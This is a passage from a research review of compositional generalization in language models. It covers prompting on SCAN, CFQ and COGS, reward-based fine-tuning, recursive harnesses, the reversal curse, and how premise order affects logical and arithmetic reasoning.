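*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that the length split keeps phrases like "look around right thrice" out of training, but one of the prompt's eight examples shows how to divide "look around right thrice and walk". This command belongs to the test set because it takes 25 actions, although the example doesn't give them. The 99.7% is therefore not comparable with the 20.8% of the best recurrent network, which was given no example of such phrases.

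The model still has to apply the plan to thousands of other commands, and the older code-davinci-001 scored only 60.7% with the same prompts. The better model made only 13 errors. In seven it treated "after" as "and", and in the other six it misapplied "twice" or "thrice". In one command, it wrote a right turn and a run nine times for "run around right thrice", which required 12. These errors look like slips in carrying out a known procedure.

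Ordinary sentences are harder to divide than SCAN commands, which Drozdov and colleagues compare to arithmetic expressions because the words apply in a fixed order and each phrase means the same everywhere. In CFQ, the dataset of questions about films, the translation of a phrase can depend on the rest of the question. The researchers therefore used a series of prompts to make the model identify clauses, noun phrases and verbs. Software then chose worked examples with similar structures, and the model translated increasingly complex questions.

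This method reached 95% on the hardest CFQ splits, where the best earlier result was below 91%. Its examples came from about 1% of the training data. On COGS it reached 99.2%, with examples from a pool of 89 that the researchers selected by hand.

The COGS result needs two qualifications. Drozdov and colleagues used formulas without numbered variables, which avoids a difficulty that Wu, Manning and Potts later identified. Drozdov and colleagues' procedure also handled deep nesting, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that …", by repeatedly applying a prompt that removes the outermost clause, so the model had to recognise only one clause at a time. Like the rule-following fine-tuning described earlier, these prompts show that a model can carry out a general procedure when people provide one, but not that it would find the procedure itself.

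### Rewarding the whole answer

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of a correct answer. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, asked whether rewarding complete answers would teach recombination better. They first fine-tuned two language models in the ordinary way. Each model then generated eight answers to every training question, and further training made the better answers more likely. In the simpler version, an answer received a reward of 1 if exactly right and 0 otherwise.

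The strength of each adjustment depends on

(reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is no difference in reward to learn from. The method can therefore only strengthen right answers that the model already produces some of the time.

| Model and training | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | CFQ, hardest splits |
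|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 11.9% | 69.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with rewards | 18.5% | 71.5% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 18.4% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards | 22.7% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 80.5% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right actions and the right pattern, raised Llama's score on the length split to 23.4% but otherwise made little difference.

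Fu and Liu also counted how many commands the Llama model solved at least once in ten attempts. On the length split, the fine-tuned model solved 11.0% on the first attempt and 23.8% within ten. After training with the detailed reward, it solved 23.9% on the first attempt but only 24.4% within ten. The rewards made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and added hardly any new ones.

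The ceiling of about 24% is not far above the 19.8% that the previous section's phrase-joiner would score with memorised phrases. Despite years of progress in pretraining, these fine-tuned models did about as badly on the length split as the recurrent networks of 2017. Zhou and colleagues got a much higher score from an older model by showing it how to divide the commands.

### Programs that divide long tasks

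Software can take over some of the work that Zhou and colleagues did with prompts. A harness is the program around a language model that selects the text the model receives and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. In many harnesses, the model receives the entire history of its work at every step, so longer tasks produce longer and less familiar inputs. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses that avoid this.

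Their main example is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model, and combines the results. To count certain questions in a long list, the code can have a model label each short batch separately and add up the labels. A list eight times as long needs more calls, but each call looks much the same.

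Zhang and colleagues trained models on short tasks and tested them on tasks two to 64 times as long. With the RLM harness, performance on the long tasks rose with performance on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. The strategies also carried over to new subjects. For example, a model that had learned to search for similar writing styles did better at searching for similar mathematics problems.

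Transfer was weaker when the new tasks needed a different plan. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on eight difficult sets of long tasks.

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No harness | 30.5 |
| RLM harness, no extra training | 46.1 |
| RLM harness, trained on the short tasks | 48.5 |
| RLM harness, trained on worked solutions to artificial tasks | 58.5 |

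The last improvement, given as 26.9% in the abstract, is a gain of 12.4 points over the score of 46.1. It depended on knowledge of the test. For each of the eight sets, Zhang and colleagues gave another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, separate examples of the same kind of task. The model looked for a program that would solve them, then built artificial tasks that had different content but could be solved by the same program. As in Lake and Baroni's study, the training covered the kind of recombination that the test required, but not the test questions.

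A harness doesn't help every model either. An older, weaker Qwen model averaged 22.6 without a harness but 15.3 with the untrained RLM. Such a model has to learn how to divide a task before dividing it helps.

Much of the recombination in these systems happens in ordinary code, which can repeat a step any number of times without becoming less reliable. Zhang and colleagues call the harnesses neurosymbolic for this reason. The harnesses' success is compatible with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that systematic thought needs symbols with parts, but a neural network writes the code and determines how the task is divided.

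In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how well the trained model could combine whole tasks. They selected 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in sequences of four, in which each right answer unlocked the next task. The model completed 55.2% of the sequences. At its earlier success rate, it would have completed about 90% (0.975⁴), even without the second attempt that the rules allowed at each task.

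The model had been solving all four tasks in one growing history. When the prompt included a hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the model, its score fell to 47.2%. Training on examples of this strategy raised its score to 77.5%. The same training lowered the score of the original Qwen model, which had not learned to solve the individual tasks reliably, from 19.3% to 9.9%.

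## Facts and premises in a different order

Rearranging Fodor and Pylyshyn's example "John loves the girl" into "the girl loves John" gives a different thought, which may be false. Other rearrangements preserve the truth. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Likewise, the premises of an argument support the same conclusion in any order. Language models have had trouble with both reversed facts and reordered premises.

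Swapping the two halves of a fact can make it false, as when "every dog is a mammal" becomes "every mammal is a dog". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines a reversal by the inverse relation, so "A is the mother of B" becomes "B is a child of A".

### Invented people

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can recall it in the other. They used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that the facts could not have appeared in pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

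The table shows how the largest version of GPT-3 did on newly worded questions.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model might still have formed a link from the film to Daphne Barrington that was too weak to make her name its first choice. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes, and in 11 of the runs the random names were slightly more probable on average.

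This comparison may not be entirely fair, because the random names may have included some that the model had been trained to give after a description. That training would have made those names more probable and could have hidden a small gain for the right name. A smaller experiment with Llama-7B avoids this problem. Berglund and colleagues trained it on one fact in 30 wordings, adjusting a prefix to the prompt instead of the model's weights. The model then predicted the name no better after the right description than after descriptions of other people.

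Order also mattered for instructions. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" later answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Models trained on "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", which means the same thing, answered less than 7% correctly.

### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people, without fine-tuning. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child instead, it succeeded for 33% of these pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

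The two percentages are not directly comparable. The second covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score for naming parents on those pairs was 100% by construction. The Llama models provide a better comparison because their pairs were chosen using GPT-4's answers, not their own. They were also much better at naming the parent than the child. They had no training in refusing personal questions, so such refusals can't explain the gap.

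This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with invented people, because nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows how often the training data stated each fact in each order. Berglund and colleagues call its conclusions tentative.

### Why learning A to B does not teach B to A

When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it has to predict the film from the name. Training therefore raises P(B | A), the probability of the film given the name. The reverse question depends on P(A | B). Probability theory connects the two:

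P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

A program could use this formula to answer the reverse question by checking how strongly every known name predicts the film. But next-token training does not require a network to do this. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training step adds information about the film to the network's representation of the name, but does not add information about the name to its representation of the film. They call the step "myopic" because it depends only on the current prediction.

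This also explains why reversing a fact is harder than swapping the inputs of the invented operation ⊕. The inputs of ⊕ come before the result whatever their order, so the model always predicts the result. Reversing a fact exchanges the question and the answer, which is more like finding the missing number in 58 + ? = 85 than changing 27 + 58 to 58 + 27.

Training on many other facts in both directions doesn't solve the problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a small network from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts. All but 200 appeared in both directions, yet with next-token training the network's accuracy on the reversals of those 200 was close to zero.

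Masked training, which hides part of a sentence and has the network fill it in from the words on both sides, raised accuracy to 100%. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the older masked model BERT-Large reached 86.4%, and Gemma 3 4B, a next-token model fine-tuned with a similar method, reached 45.0%. But accuracy fell to zero when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first item of a fact, so the network never had to predict it. This strongly supports Berglund and colleagues' explanation.

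The success of masked training is also less impressive because a network that has filled in the blank in "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has already been trained to go from the film to the name, and only has to apply this to a question in a different form. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign that the networks connected the two directions internally. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and the networks seemed to store them as separate entries. The tests looked for simple, linear connections, so they could have missed a more complicated one.

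Other evidence on training methods is mixed. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports accuracy of about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. Diffusion language models also learn to fill in hidden words, but *DiffER* (2026) found that they failed badly on direct reversals. The paper attributes these failures partly to training data that state facts mostly in one direction.

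### Changing the training data

A more direct remedy is to train on the reversed text as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the word order but kept names and other chosen phrases intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would become "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". This is ungrammatical, but the model now has to predict the name from the film. With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversals than ordinary ones. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more ordinary text would not be enough, because many facts appear only rarely even in a training set of trillions of words.

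Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, dispute that the failure to reverse facts is an inherent limit of next-token models. With a change to the fine-tuning data that they call an identity bridge, a model with a billion weights got about 50% of reversals right, compared with almost none when trained on the forward facts alone. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data.

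### The same facts in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact if it is in the prompt. When Berglund and colleagues put each statement in the prompt with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of all sizes scored 97 to 100%, so they had no general difficulty with the reverse question. This was an easy test, because the models only had to copy the answer from the prompt, but some small models still fail. According to *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 preferred a wrong name when it had to reverse a father-son relation stated in the prompt.

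In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of facts or put the whole set in its prompt. They scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right answer and to several wrong ones, without showing it the options.

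On the invented celebrities, the model was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favored names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. Some of the zero scores in reversal tests may therefore reflect a strong bias toward certain names as well as a missing link between description and name.

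The prompt's advantage was smaller for made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Nonsense words seem to make a long prompt harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered accuracy.

Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger system. Lampinen and colleagues built such a system from 110 real categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense words. Fine-tuned models reversed some of these facts at rates above chance. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have been trained on the fact that eagles have wings, and can use that fact to associate eagles with birds. Reversal tests on real knowledge therefore call for caution, because success may come from related facts.

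Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training facts, and added these to the fine-tuning data. With this addition, fine-tuning worked nearly as well as putting the facts in the prompt, and often better. The model could therefore make the inferences when the facts were in the prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning did not store the conclusions. Chan and colleagues' small transformers, however, followed a rule more reliably when they had learned the examples through training than when the examples were in the prompt, so neither way of learning is better in general.

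These results come from one family of models. On some tests, such as combining two facts to reach a conclusion, fine-tuning a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash worked better than putting the information in its prompt.

### Reverse questions for GPT-5 and Gemini 3

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that led up to it, and as recalled only if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%.

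Reverse questions were harder for the models than direct ones, but not in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had the reversed facts but could not retrieve them. A simpler explanation for the multiple-choice result is that a model can work backwards from the options. If a question asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and lists Tom Cruise, the model can start from Tom Cruise and recall his mother, which is the direction it learned. Lampinen and colleagues did not show their models the options, so those models could not do this.

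Writing out their reasoning let models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped particularly with reverse questions. A model that lists possible answers and checks each one would again be using the forward direction. The reversal problem therefore remained in 2025 models, though it was much less severe than in the experiments with invented people. The training data for these models probably contained many of the facts in both directions.

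### Whether people have the same problem

People also recall things more easily in the order they learned them. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which backward recall was harder, and one that suggests forward and backward recall use different mechanisms. If people have this difficulty too, it may be weak evidence of whether a system has learned a rule.

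The comparison with people is only partly convincing. Reciting a list backwards requires recovering a long sequence, whereas reversing a fact requires recovering a single link. Recall in the human studies was also slower or less accurate rather than absent, and Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as theirs. But they didn't give people the same 30 facts to study, so the size of the difference is unknown. People can also think about a new fact while learning it and notice that it answers the reverse question. Lampinen and colleagues' added training data give a model something similar.

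### Shuffled premises

Tests of premise order put all the necessary information in the prompt, so a failure can't come from a missing link in memory. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models logic problems with made-up words, such as "If fum, then wozz". Each problem listed facts about Alice and the four to 12 rules needed for a proof, sometimes mixed with irrelevant ones. The model had to prove a conclusion, and the proof counted only if every step was valid.

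The researchers measured order with Kendall's tau, the share of rule pairs in the same order as in the proof minus the share in the opposite order. Tau is 1 when the rules are in proof order, −1 when they are exactly reversed and around 0 when they are thoroughly shuffled. The table shows the share of correct proofs for problems with 12 necessary rules and no irrelevant ones.

| Model | 1 (proof order) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 (reversed) |
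|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules followed the proof. Irrelevant rules made the effect of order larger, as did longer proofs.

A small loss of reliability at each step could produce these drops. If errors are independent, GPT-4-turbo's 96.5% corresponds to 99.7% accuracy on each of the 12 steps, and its 82.0% corresponds to 98.4%. The model could still apply the rules in a shuffled problem, but it made about five times as many mistakes per step.

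### Why one order is harder

A reader could work through a proof by repeatedly going through the rules from top to bottom and applying each one whose conditions are already met. If every rule depends on the one before it in the proof, 12 rules in proof order take one pass. In reverse order they take 12, because each pass reaches only one new conclusion. A random order takes 6.5 passes on average.

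A transformer doesn't have to reread the text in this way, because it can draw on any earlier rule as it writes each step. But its hidden states for a rule depend only on the text up to the end of that rule. When "If B, then C" comes before "If A, then B", the hidden states for the first rule can't include the information that B follows from A.

The models' mistakes suggest that they tended to work through the rules in the order given. When the next rule needed a fact they had not proved, they often invented it. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 30.0% when they were in reverse order.

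The number of passes can't be the whole explanation. If it were, reverse order would be the hardest for both models, but it was the hardest only for PaLM 2-L, not for GPT-4-turbo. Chen and colleagues point out that reverse order suits another method, starting from the conclusion and looking for rules that would establish it. They suggest that the models' general preference for proof order comes from their left-to-right design or from patterns in their training text.

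### Reordered word problems

Chen and colleagues also rearranged the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems without changing the answers.

| Model | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses ten bills on the way home. At home he spends half of the remaining bills, triples the money he has left and changes it all into five-dollar bills. He starts with 50 bills, gets home with 40 and has 20 left after spending half. Tripling that $400 gives him $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. The reordered version mentions the loss last, and all four models got it wrong. The published incorrect response subtracts ten five-dollar bills at the end and gets 290.

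These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because the researchers looked for an order that made a model fail. Readers also normally assume that events in a story happened in the order they are told. The reordered problem still has only one sensible answer, but a reader has to notice that "while getting home" refers back to an earlier time. The logic problems are a cleaner test because their rules have no chronological order.

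### Premise order in models of 2025 and 2026

Later studies still found effects of premise order, but no order was best for every model and task. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises of problems that tempt people into fallacies significantly reduced the fallacies of most models, as it can in people. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments from general statements that allow exceptions. Putting the specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy on one type of argument from 0% to about 80% but made GPT-4 Turbo worse.

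*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The order of the conditions significantly affected accuracy on every type of problem. On one type, though, shuffling them helped, perhaps because it broke up misleading groups of neighbouring conditions.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested a different task, in which models extract the answer from a written chain of reasoning, and found that shuffling the chain's lines had almost no effect. This is consistent with the other results, because a finished chain already contains the intermediate conclusions that a model would otherwise have to derive.

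The most recent test combines reordering with reversal. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a queue of between four and 1,024 people in sentences like "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Also reversing every sentence, as in "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

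Jiang and Zhai's original sentences were already in random order, so they compared one shuffle with another rather than with the order of the queue. The small effect of reshuffling therefore does not show that newer models have overcome the problem that Chen and colleagues found. The question also allows a shortcut, because when every sentence says "in front of", the person at the front is only ever the first name in a sentence. A model that relied on this position would go wrong when the sentences were turned round, which may partly explain the larger drop.

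Written reasoning removed nearly all the errors at these lengths. The table shows average results for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, over all queue lengths up to 1,024. In the rewritten version, the researchers turned round some or all of the sentences and reshuffled them.

| Reasoning effort | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% |
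| High | 99.9% | 99.4% |

At high effort, the model still used about 68% more reasoning tokens on the rewritten version than on the original. With 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94.0% on the original and 65.0% on the rewritten version. At that length, Jiang and Zhai also changed how they chose which sentences to turn round, so length alone may not explain the drop.

A model can give the same answer in every order and still represent the orders differently. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 models with one to eight billion weights shuffled lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, and asked for values such as G(F(3)). The study compared the distance between a model's average hidden states for different orders with the variation among problems in the same order. More accurate models tended to separate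 the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between accuracy and separation of 0.62 to 0.86 across three versions of the task.

One possible reason is that a model has to track each rule's position to find it again. But Tao's evidence is only a correlation, and for three-step problems it was no longer statistically significant after accounting for model size.
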